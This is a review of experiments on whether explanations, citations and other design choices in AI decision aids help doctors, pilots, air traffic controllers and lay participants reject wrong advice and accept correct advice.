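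Links to sources may help users more than explanations do. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites experiments with language models by Kim and colleagues, in which explanations could make people rely more on the answers, while links to sources could help them reject wrong ones. Both also made people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Explanations made no significant difference to either result.

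Whether the people or the AI were better at the task mattered more. When people were better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the combination was worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a study that used the same design for several tasks. In classifying photographs of birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and people with the AI 90 percent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55, 73 and 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI's answer. If so, the results may be more encouraging for experienced pilots than for online participants, provided the AI isn't much better than the pilots.

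Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated the analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find the studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. The update covers experiments with generative AI, while the first analysis included almost none. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

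That finding doesn't show that explanations helped people to reject bad advice. The gains over people alone were also larger when the AI was better than the people, who can then improve just by accepting more of its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues treat such comparisons between studies as exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ in other ways from those without them.

### Making the advice cheap to check

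Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it helps people verify the advice. A list of the factors that influenced a model describes how it reached an answer, but rarely shows whether the answer is right. A path drawn through a maze does both, because anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation made the AI's answer verifiable. In all five cases where it did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three it also happened when people saw the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation. However, the results were already known when Fok and Weld decided which explanations made answers verifiable.

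One of the five, a maze experiment, tests the idea more directly. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked people to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

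In small and medium-sized mazes, seeing the path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same information but were harder to follow and did not help. In a follow-up with 15 participants, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and no one accepted a wrong exit.

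Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. Participants accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. A crew has far stronger reasons to be right but may have only a few seconds to check. The invented adviser already shows the crosswind beside the limit, and adding the tower's radio frequency would make checking quicker.

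Few safety-critical decisions are as easy to verify as a path through a maze. The tower can confirm the wind at A now, but nobody can confirm what it will be in 18 minutes. Checking one option also doesn't show that it is the best. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits where the task is to find the nearest. They expect that showing users a path to the recommended exit would not help much, but that showing them the shortest paths to all three would. Similarly, a crew can't verify that B is the best airport from facts about B alone.

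This limits another of their claims, that for a single decision it hardly matters whether an explanation is faithful as long as it lets people verify the answer. The claim holds when people can check the answer completely. But suppose the adviser chose B because the airline has a maintenance base there, and gave the crosswind at A as its reason. The crew could confirm the crosswind with the tower and still not know whether C would have been better. When users can verify only part of the advice, they have to trust that the stated reason is the real one for the part they can't check.

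### Making users think before they accept

An explanation that is easy to check doesn't help a user who never looks at it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people seldom study each explanation and instead form a general view of how competent the AI is. They tested three *cognitive forcing functions*, which are designs meant to make people think. Depending on the design, people answered before they saw the advice, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it.

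The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI recommended the right ingredient for 75 percent of the meals. When it was wrong, people who immediately saw its advice and explanation followed it 64 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for people using the three more demanding designs. The first group chose the right ingredient in 8 percent of these cases and the second in 27 percent. People without any AI did so in 49 percent, so when the AI was wrong, even people using the more demanding designs did worse than people with no advice.

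Accuracy over all the meals was almost the same, 56 percent with immediate advice and 57 percent with the three designs. People caught more errors with the three designs but were barely more accurate overall, so they must have made less use of correct advice. The averages imply that their accuracy on meals where the advice was correct fell from roughly 72 to 67 percent. This is the reverse of what happened in the invented trial, and it could be worthwhile where accepting bad advice does much more harm than rejecting good advice.

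However, people found the designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. The benefits were greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three designs, so it isn't clear that answering first works better than a delay.

Their findings complicate the measurement of reliance, because asking users for their own answer first is the standard way to measure the effect of advice, but it also makes them think harder. Crews that write down an airport before they see the adviser's choice may reject more bad advice in the simulator than they will in flight, where the recommendation appears immediately. Planners could add a group that sees the advice immediately and compare how much right and wrong advice each group accepts. They can calculate sensitivity for both groups,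 since the formula doesn't use first answers.

### Giving evidence instead of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller proposes that AI systems give people evidence for and against their own ideas instead of a recommendation. At a talk he gave, all but three of more than 100 people preferred a friend who does this to one who gives an opinion and defends it. Their preference is weak support for the proposal, because people in the meal experiment tended to do worse with designs they liked. Miller intends the approach for important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to consider. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) adds that the approach takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation.

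Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with a measure called the *weight of evidence*. For a hypothesis h and a fact x, it is

> weight = log [ P(x if h is true) ÷ P(x if h is false) ]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose the hypothesis is that the crosswind at A is above the limit. If a forecast of 34 knots is eight times as likely when the hypothesis is true as when it is false, the forecast's weight is ln 8, or about 2.1. If a report of 20 knots from the tower is 50 times as likely when the hypothesis is false, the report's weight is −ln 50, or about −3.9. The total is about −1.8, so the evidence favors a crosswind within the limit.

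Adding the weights assumes that the facts are independent. If the system counted the same forecast twice because two weather services had published it, the total would be +0.2 and would favor rejecting A.

In the experiment, 302 people estimated whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The model's prediction was wrong for half of the houses. The table shows how often, on average, participants' answers matched the model's correct predictions and its wrong ones, and the sensitivity calculated from these averages.

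| What participants saw | Matched right predictions | Matched wrong predictions | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction and the evidence about it | 82% | 74% | 0.28 |
| The same evidence without the prediction | 59% | 54% | 0.12 |
| Evidence for and against all three price ranges, without the prediction | 76% | 53% | 0.61 |

Just hiding the prediction made people repeat fewer of the model's mistakes, but also miss many of its right answers. Only people who saw the evidence on all three price ranges became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. This fits Fok and Weld's view that people need to see the alternatives to check a choice between them. Those who saw all the evidence didn't take significantly longer, but every group averaged about a minute and a half per house, more than a busy crew could spare.

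The evidence can itself be wrong. For one house, it pointed strongly to a medium price when the true price was high, and in a follow-up study all participants chose medium. A crew would have the same problem if the adviser presented three airports fairly but used an outdated forecast for each.

Developers could also combine the two approaches by giving a recommendation and adding the case for another option only when the system is unsure. Bansal and colleagues tried this by highlighting words in favor of both answers when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the uncertain recommendations less often, but their final answers were not significantly more accurate. This may be because those who doubted the AI still had to find the right answer themselves.

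## What tests with doctors have found

Most of the people who followed bad advice about apartments, used cars and photographs of meals had no training in the task. Doctors are trained, and they can compare a system's advice with an X-ray or a patient's record. In experiments, this protects them from only some bad advice.

### Wrong advice with a reason attached

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 US clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Each clinician handled five cases without advice and 12 with it. The researchers wrote the advice themselves, presented it as the output of machine learning, and made a third of the recommendations wrong. For example, they recommended venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure,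 although guidelines prefer other drugs for such patients.

Some recommendations had no explanation. Others had a placebo explanation, stating only that the advice was based on the patient's diagnosis codes. A third group came with a list of four features of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the advice, and a fourth came with experts' rules of thumb, such as favoring sedating drugs for people with insomnia. Five specialists had rated every drug for every patient as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the clinicians' scores are the averages of those ratings.

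| Explanation | Score after right advice | Score after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features of the patient | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Without advice, the clinicians scored 0.357. The list of features was the only explanation associated with a significant difference from that score, which was lower (0.262) when the advice was wrong. The list may still be no worse than giving no explanation (0.298), since the two confidence intervals overlap widely.

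The clinicians also made little use of correct advice. Following every recommendation would have scored 0.667, but with advice they averaged 0.356, almost the same as they scored alone. This may be partly because the researchers attributed each recommendation to a different model, so the clinicians could not learn how reliable any one model was. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for those who were not familiar with it at all. Yet clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning tended to rate the recommendations as more helpful.

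In a trial that Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023, the explanations pointed to the error. According to The Hospitalist, 226 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants saw AI predictions with explanations, and 231 saw them without. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing to fail. Three of the six cases with AI predictions used a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The explanations marked the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that for the biased models, the marked parts were irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80.

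Clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time without AI. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. Explanations reduced the loss by 2.3 points (after rounding), with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. This interval doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit, but even a reduction of 7.2 points would leave more than a third of the loss.

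To benefit from a highlight over bone, a doctor has to realize that the model is probably treating thin bones as a sign of old age, and old age as a sign of disease. The doctor then has to give the prediction less weight.

### Specialists and other doctors

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, compared 106 radiologists with 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often read X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor reviewed eight chest X-rays with a suggested diagnosis, and the analysis included six of them. On half of the images, arrows pointed to the area that had led to the diagnosis. The arrows improved the non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7 percent. The radiologists' gain of 3.4 percent could have been due to chance, though they had less room to improve.

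However, all of the advice was correct, and a diagnosis counted as accurate if the doctor agreed with the advice, so a doctor who accepted every suggestion without opening an image would have had a perfect score. The results therefore don't show whether doctors saw more in the X-rays or were just more willing to agree. The arrows were also probably better than a model's would be, because a senior radiologist drew them. Gaube and colleagues expect that their participants would have accepted wrong advice too, because doctors in their earlier experiment often did. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, a pilot study, also tested only correct advice.

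AI predictions help specialists, but it is less clear that the explanations do. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time on their own, 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent when a saliency map was added. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The experiment was one of only eight studies, or 16 percent of those in the review, that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

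In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, ten lung cancer specialists and ten other doctors predicted whether patients' disease would be controlled. Seeing a model's predictions with SHAP explanations raised their accuracy from 57 to 65 percent. Specialists improved about as much as the others at identifying the patients whose disease would be controlled. But the doctors also gave more false positives, so part of that improvement came from predicting control more often. No group saw the predictions without the explanations, so the predictions alone may account for the whole gain in accuracy.

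### What intensive-care doctors did, looked at and reported

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe hourly doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Because nobody knows the best doses, the researchers measured how far prescriptions moved from those of doctors who received no AI advice, and did not classify any advice as wrong.

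An AI recommendation shifted the fluid dose doctors chose by 90 milliliters an hour on average. Adding an explanation did not increase the shift, which was 85 milliliters an hour. The explanation listed the five features that made the patient most typical of a group of earlier patients. This shows why the system put the patient in that group, but not why the dose suits the group, and several doctors commented that the features made little physiological sense. Doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained advice more closely.

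The same team then tested 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*). Each doctor handled six patients. Two of the six AI recommendations were unsafe because they called for extreme doses. Every recommendation came with four explanations: its advantage over other doses, the predicted effect on the risk of death, the most important features and the most influential training examples.

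Doctors said they would stop 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones if the system were about to carry them out. They said they would either stop or ask a senior colleague about 92 percent of the unsafe ones. When the nurse argued for a different decision, the doctors changed their dose only 5 percent of the time.

The explanations probably had little to do with this. Half of the doctors provided usable eye-tracking data, which Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analyzed in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*. On average, these 19 doctors' eyes settled on the AI screen 962 times in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones. Almost all of the additional looks went to the recommendation. The doctors looked at each explanation 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones, a difference too small to be conclusive with so few doctors. They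 also did not look back more at the chart or the monitor. They may simply have recognized that the dose was absurd.

The doctors' ratings of the explanations did not match where they looked. They rated the training examples 1.4 out of 4, compared with 3.2 for the explanations in general. But they looked at the training examples 6.1 times as much as chance would predict from their size on the screen, more than at any other explanation. A low rating therefore doesn't mean that people ignored an explanation. The doctors may have looked for so long because the examples were confusing, so gaze doesn't measure usefulness.

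Rejecting advice doesn't always free a doctor from its influence. Festor and colleagues also calculated how far each dose moved toward the recommended one, as a share of the original gap, and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice. Suppose a doctor plans to give 100 milliliters an hour and the system recommends 1,000. A doctor who moves a tenth of the way prescribes 190, nearly double the original plan, and may still report having rejected the advice. (These figures are invented.)

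Doctors can also make good use of poor advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical-care doctors up to six complex sepsis cases each. The advice named one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Five experts had rated every possible treatment in advance.

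| Advice | Best treatment chosen | Expected if doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Giving a single recommendation was significantly better than showing options to avoid, but not significantly better than giving no advice. When the recommendation was poor, doctors often chose a neighboring plan, with slightly more or less of a drug. These plans were much more likely to be the best treatment than plans further away. A test that records only whether doctors accept or reject advice would not show this.

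The result also makes it less clear that showing people several options helps. People estimating house prices did best when they saw evidence for and against every price range. The doctors got lists of treatments rather than a balanced account of the evidence, and some were frustrated that the options conflicted. Showing several options may therefore help only if users also get a way to choose between them.

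### When a language model gives its reasons

A language model can write a paragraph of medical reasoning, which is easier to read than a heat map. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations with 101 US radiologists, who diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked alone. The others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4, which newer models have since overtaken, in one of three formats.

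| Format | GPT-4's main diagnosis was right | Radiologists gave the same diagnosis when it was wrong | Gain in accuracy over working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 25–31% | 5.0 points |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% | 63–80% | 2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% | 12.2 points |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the steps helped radiologists recognize mistakes. The table supports this only when the steps are compared with the list of five diagnoses, which may have made people less likely to think of a sixth. Radiologists repeated wrong diagnoses about as often with the steps as with hardly any explanation.

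Some of the advantage came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its steps. Radiologists also accepted more of its correct diagnoses. The advantage remained when a statistical model adjusted for whether the advice was right, but it disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. Few difficult cases remained in that analysis, so that result isn't decisive.

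Radiologists don't seem to have examined GPT-4's reasoning very closely. When its diagnosis was right, they agreed with it 91 percent of the time if its step-by-step reasoning was correct and 94 percent of the time if the reasoning contained errors. They may have recognized the right diagnosis for themselves, though GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes three other trials that compared doctors who could use a language model with doctors who had conventional resources. In 2024, Goh and colleagues found that GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In 2025, they found that doctors using it made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In 2026, Everett and colleagues found that doctors made better diagnoses with AI, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors with AI were not clearly better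 than AI alone in any of the three trials.

Citations may offer a better check than reasoning, because the doctor can read the source. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries to answer 16 questions each. The doctors then saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each passage supported the model's answer and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

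Doctors' final answers depended greatly on whether they thought the citations supported the model's answer. When the doctor was wrong and the model right, doctors switched to the right answer in 77 percent of cases if they saw support in at least one citation, and in 34 percent if they saw none. When the doctor was right and the model wrong, doctors kept the right answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they saw support, and in 23 of 25 if they saw none.

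The model's wrong answers often looked well supported. For 192 of the questions, three doctors each rated the citations. The published percentages imply that the model got 24 of these questions wrong, and that for 11 of them at least two doctors found a supporting citation. A cited passage can be accurate and relevant to the disease without answering the question about the particular patient.

Chanda and colleagues did not randomly vary the citations, and no group saw the answers without them. A doctor who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously, despite instructions to judge them separately. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain or harm the citations caused.

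### Expertise, checking and the kind of error

Expertise helps doctors most when their training covers the error. Intensive-care doctors know what an extreme dose looks like, but in a 2021 study cited by Nagendran and colleagues, only 10 percent of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. Wrong advice can also mislead specialists. Most of the clinicians who did worse after wrong advice about antidepressants were psychiatrists.

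Less experienced doctors can partly make up for their inexperience by asking for help. In the simulated ward, doctors with under five years of intensive-care experience stopped 79 percent of unsafe recommendations, compared with 83 percent for senior doctors. The junior doctors asked for a second opinion far more often. Counting such requests as catching the error raises the figures to 94 percent for junior doctors and 91 percent for senior doctors. A hospital would lose this protection at night if nobody were available to give a second opinion.

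Doctors can usefully check an explanation against the image or the record only if they know what to check for. An arrow accompanying a proposed diagnosis of a collapsed lung shows where to look for the edge of the lung, so the doctor can check whether it is visible there. A highlight over the ribs marks a location without indicating what to look for.

The explanation must also contain something that conflicts with the wrong advice. A list of features that favor venlafaxine doesn't mention the patient's blood pressure unless the model used it. A line reading "no heart disease on record" would let anyone who had read the patient's history see the error. Doctors shown the rules of thumb, which covered reasons to avoid a drug, scored highest after wrong advice, though the difference could easily have been due to chance.

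These comparisons are only suggestive, because the experiments differ in many ways at once. None held the advice constant while varying whether the explanation could reveal the error. Such a trial would be fairly easy to run. Two groups of doctors would see the same wrong recommendation, and only one group would also see the fact that contradicted it.

### Can an explanation justify a decision about one patient?

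Ghassemi and colleagues call it a false hope that explaining an AI system's decisions about individual patients will build trust, make the system transparent and reduce bias. Current methods can roughly describe how a model behaves across many cases, which is useful to developers, but for a single patient the doctor has to work out what the explanation means. If a heat map marks the correct part of a lung, doctors are likely to assume that the model used the signs they would have looked for, when it may have responded to a medical device.

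Babic and colleagues argue that because many medical AI devices use black-box models, a rule requiring explanations now would in practice require explanations constructed after the fact. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that doctors may take a correlation in an explanation to be a cause. For example, a model might correctly associate a drug with a higher risk of death because doctors give it to the sickest patients, and stopping the drug would then be a mistake.

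*Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (2022) argues that explanations need not be exhaustive if they let doctors and patients understand what the model's output means for care, and that the minimum should depend on the risks of each use. Cinà and colleagues, who want explanations as well as trials, also distinguish between uses. Ploug and Holm (2025) argue in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests. For example, a map that satisfied a radiologist might not help a patient decide about surgery.

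The trials mostly support Ghassemi and colleagues, who doubted in 2021 that explanations protect doctors from bad advice. The best evidence is Jabbour's trial, where doctors' accuracy fell by 9 points even though the explanations showed that the AI was relying on irrelevant features. These results don't rule out that other kinds of explanation could work, and the trials of written reasoning and citations came after the 2021 argument.

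Their alternative, rigorous validation, has a similar gap for individual patients. Sivaraman and colleagues tested their sepsis model on the records of 6,928 patients, using a score that combined survival with changes in the severity of illness. Overall, the model's recommendations scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors' actual decisions. For patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, they scored 2.98 points lower, although that figure is uncertain. The overall result was good evidence about the average patient, but a doctor who relied on it might have followed the wrong advice for a patient in this group. Validating the model separately for such groups reduces the problem, but every patient belongs to many groups, and some are too small to test.

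Much of the dispute is about whether an explanation has to justify trusting the model or justify the treatment. An unfaithful explanation can't justify trusting the model, but the facts in it, such as the patient's blood pressure, may still justify the treatment. The doctor then has to judge whether those facts support the treatment, and the dermatologists' experience with citations shows how easily doctors can misjudge evidence.

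### From the vignette to the ward

Nearly all of these experiments used vignettes, which are short written cases, sometimes with images. No patient could come to harm, and most participants could take as long as they liked. The critical-care doctors took a median of 106 seconds per case. On a ward, a doctor might have less time to look at the screen but could examine the patient, order another test, or wait an hour to see whether a treatment worked. Having less time would make errors harder to catch, but these other options would make them easier to catch, so it isn't clear whether vignettes overstate or understate the danger.

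The AI's advice was wrong in one in three cases in the antidepressant and simulated ward trials, and in half of the AI-assisted cases in Jabbour's trial. Doctors who met so many errors in a working system would probably stop using it. No trial in this section followed doctors for long enough to measure how alert they stay when errors are rare.

The simulated ward was more realistic but also had limits. The researchers told doctors beforehand that nobody had yet tested the system on current patients, which may have made them more cautious. They also chose extreme doses because it is hard to prove that a moderately wrong dose is harmful. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the extreme doses may have inflated the share of unsafe advice that doctors stopped. A dose that is 20 percent too high would be harder to notice, and an explanation might matter more in that case.

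The experiments are better evidence that an explanation format can fail than of how often it will fail in a hospital. They measured whether doctors agreed with experts, matched a known diagnosis or changed a dose, but not whether patients recovered. Results for patients can differ from results on those measures. Festor and colleagues cite an alert for acute kidney injury that performed well on past records but made outcomes worse when a hospital started using it.

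## What tests with controllers, pilots, drivers and robot operators have found

The doctors in most of these experiments worked on cases that did not change, whereas pilots and controllers face situations that change while they think. Some of the systems they supervise also act before anyone has approved. Trials under these conditions are few and small, but one closely resembles the invented diversion.

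### An adviser that ignored the traffic

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) gave 32 airline pilots a diversion adviser to use in a simulated Airbus A320. It ran on a tablet and listed nearby airports with their runways, weather, flying time and fuel on arrival. Each pilot used one of four versions. The first showed only the list. The second also recommended up to three airports in an emergency, and marked in yellow or red any criterion that an airport barely met or failed. The third showed the colored marks as hints throughout the flight but never recommended an airport. The fourth gave hints before the emergency and recommendations during it.

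In the last of three scenarios, a power failure closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The AI adviser recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. But other flights bound for Hamburg would go there too, and Hanover had filled up in the real event behind the scenario. The adviser had no traffic data. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI used only the information in the table, and had encouraged them to consider other factors.

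| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Time saved in an earlier engine-failure scenario, compared with the list alone |
|---|---|---|
| List only | 1 of 8 pilots | Not applicable |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Hints throughout the flight | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

Most pilots who saw only recommendations forgot a limit they had heard about that same day. Two pilots in this group did think of the traffic, and both had ignored the recommendations and worked out their own options. Training alone may therefore not be enough, and the checklist question in the invented specification looks necessary, although no pilot in this trial had one.

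The colored marks also had a drawback. Berlin's runway was slightly wet, and the adviser marked this in red. Pilots who saw only the list dismissed the wet runway in a few words or didn't mention it. Many of those who saw the red mark found it hard to ignore, even though they also thought the runway was fine. The mark was faithful, since the runway did fail the criterion, but it overemphasized a small problem.

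The trial doesn't isolate the effect of explanations, because no group saw recommendations without the marks. Each group also had only eight pilots. The only statistically significant difference was between one pilot and six, and with one of eight in the comparison group, even five of eight would have missed the usual threshold. The trial therefore can't establish that hints are safer than recommendations, though they may well be.

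In interviews afterward, three pilots wondered why the adviser had recommended a particular airport, and four wondered how it weighted the criteria. Seventeen wanted to know exactly what it took into account, for example whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. In the invented adviser's fuller message, "53 minutes of fuel left, above the 30-minute reserve" could mean 53 minutes in total or 53 minutes on top of the reserve. The first is correct, and a crew that assumed the second would think it had half an hour more fuel than it did.

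### More trust and less checking

*Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, by Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, describes a NASA experiment in which 12 airline pilots played ground operators who had to find airports for six aircraft under time pressure. The researchers varied how much information the planning software gave the pilots. At the lowest level, it named a runway. At the next, it added the chance of landing at the first attempt, such as 55 percent. At the highest, it also gave the reasons for that figure, such as the conditions on the approach. The pilots could look up the underlying data at every level.

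When the planner explained more, pilots trusted it more, accepted more of its recommendations, and were less likely to check the weather reports and charts behind them. Sadler and colleagues conclude that this confirms the importance of transparency. But the planner always recommended the runway it calculated to be best, so the trial contained no bad advice. Checking less saves pilots time when the planner is right, but it would make them more likely to miss an error in its wind data, and the trial couldn't measure how often that would happen.

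By contrast, Dao (2015) reports that 35 airline pilots in a similar ground role didn't find an earlier planner very transparent and didn't always trust its first recommendation.

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) aim for appropriate trust rather than more trust. Ternus (2024) tested an assistant that monitors the route and suggests alternate airports with 18 pilots in an A320 cockpit simulator, varying how much detail its explanations gave. Ternus (2026), in *Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance*, compares two versions of the assistant and finds that more transparency did not necessarily increase trust, but helped pilots assess whether their trust was appropriate. That would be a more useful effect than the one in the NASA experiment if the pilots' assessments are right, which a test of appropriate reliance would establish.

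In a small feedback study by Storath (2022), some pilots rejected the idea of working out during an emergency how far to trust a system. They demanded that its trustworthiness be guaranteed in advance. No developer can guarantee that, but the demand fits EASA's sequence, in which evidence about the system's performance comes before explanations to the crew.

Newer cockpit assistants do more than recommend airports. *LeRAAT* (2025) describes a language model that advises the crew using live flight and weather data from a simulator, and reports an initial evaluation by professional pilots. In autumn 2025, DLR (2025) tested an assistant by Collins Aerospace and Boeing with 21 commercial pilots. The pilots flew three scenarios, each with and without the assistant, while researchers recorded their eye movements, workload, situation awareness and decisions. This design can show whether the assistant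 helps, but it can't isolate the effect of the explanations, because pilots had either the whole assistant or none of it.

### Advice in the controller's own style

If a system recommends what the controller was already about to do, it may not need to explain much. The European project MAHALO tested this idea with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. The controllers first solved 36 conflicts by hand on a simulated radar screen. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an AI agent that handled the routine traffic by itself and proposed a turn when two aircraft were on course to come too close.

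The agent's proposals followed the controller's own style, the average style of the group, or an optimum the software calculated without regard to anyone's habits. The display showed the new heading alone, the heading with a diagram of the headings to avoid, or the heading with both that diagram and text giving the intended distance between the aircraft. Every controller worked with all nine combinations.

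Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, analyzed results from 32 controllers. The amount of explanation had no significant overall effect on any measure, though controllers tended to respond less favorably when given more. Matching the advice to a controller's own style had inconsistent effects. In each of the two Swedish scenarios, controllers agreed more with advice in their own style than with one of the two alternatives. In one Italian scenario, they preferred the calculated optimum to advice in their own style.

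The personal models were probably too crude for a fair test. Each was based on only six solutions to a given conflict, and most controllers had not always solved the same conflict the same way. In an earlier project, MUFASA, some of the advice consisted of disguised replays of 16 controllers' own solutions. The controllers accepted this advice more often, and responded to it faster, than advice that didn't match their solutions.

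The distances controllers preferred between aircraft help explain why more information didn't bring more agreement. Some controllers usually left about as much room as the software's optimum did, while others preferred clearly more or less. In one Italian scenario with the full explanation, the median controller in the first group kept the optimum's distance, while the median controller in the second changed it by 2.57 nautical miles. Both groups had been given the software's goal in the text, but the second group didn't share that goal.

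Westin and colleagues conclude that explanations should help controllers make an informed decision, which may be to disagree. A developer who measured only acceptance would have counted the explanation as a failure in the second group, even though it may have helped those controllers decide. But the trial varied the style of the advice and not its correctness, so it doesn't show whether controllers would notice a dangerous proposal. An assistant that copied their style might make dangerous proposals harder to notice, because people give little scrutiny to proposals that look like their own.

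### Explanations that controllers would keep for training

A second European project, ARTIMATION, compared three ways to present a solution to a conflict. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues tested them with 11 experienced controllers, most of them instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied a display for up to a minute, and then drew the solution they would use.

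The plain display showed the new flight paths and the instructions the controller should give. The second added a heat map of the safe and dangerous paths the software had explored. The third was a storyboard that showed the solution step by step, a less efficient alternative, and how long the controller could wait before acting.

All 11 experienced controllers preferred the plain display, mainly because it was easy to understand and let them decide faster. Six students also preferred it, while three chose the heat map and one chose the storyboard. Controllers worried that the heat map would hide information on the radar screen and that the storyboard would take up their attention while other aircraft moved.

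Surprisingly, experienced controllers gave the highest ratings for understanding how the advice came about to the plain display, which contained no reasons. They rated their understanding at 4.0 out of 5 with that display, 3.5 with the heat map and 3.2 with the storyboard. The students' ratings fell in the same order. The differences in the experienced controllers' ratings could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the explanations made people feel better informed. With the plain display, the controllers may have supplied their own reasons for a solution that looked sensible, and the heat map may have shown them how much they didn't know.

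The two groups also reacted differently when the software's solution differed from their own. Experienced controllers compared the two and expected theirs to be better, while students more often began to doubt their own. One controller was reluctant to carry out someone else's solution because it might go wrong and leave no time to catch up with the traffic.

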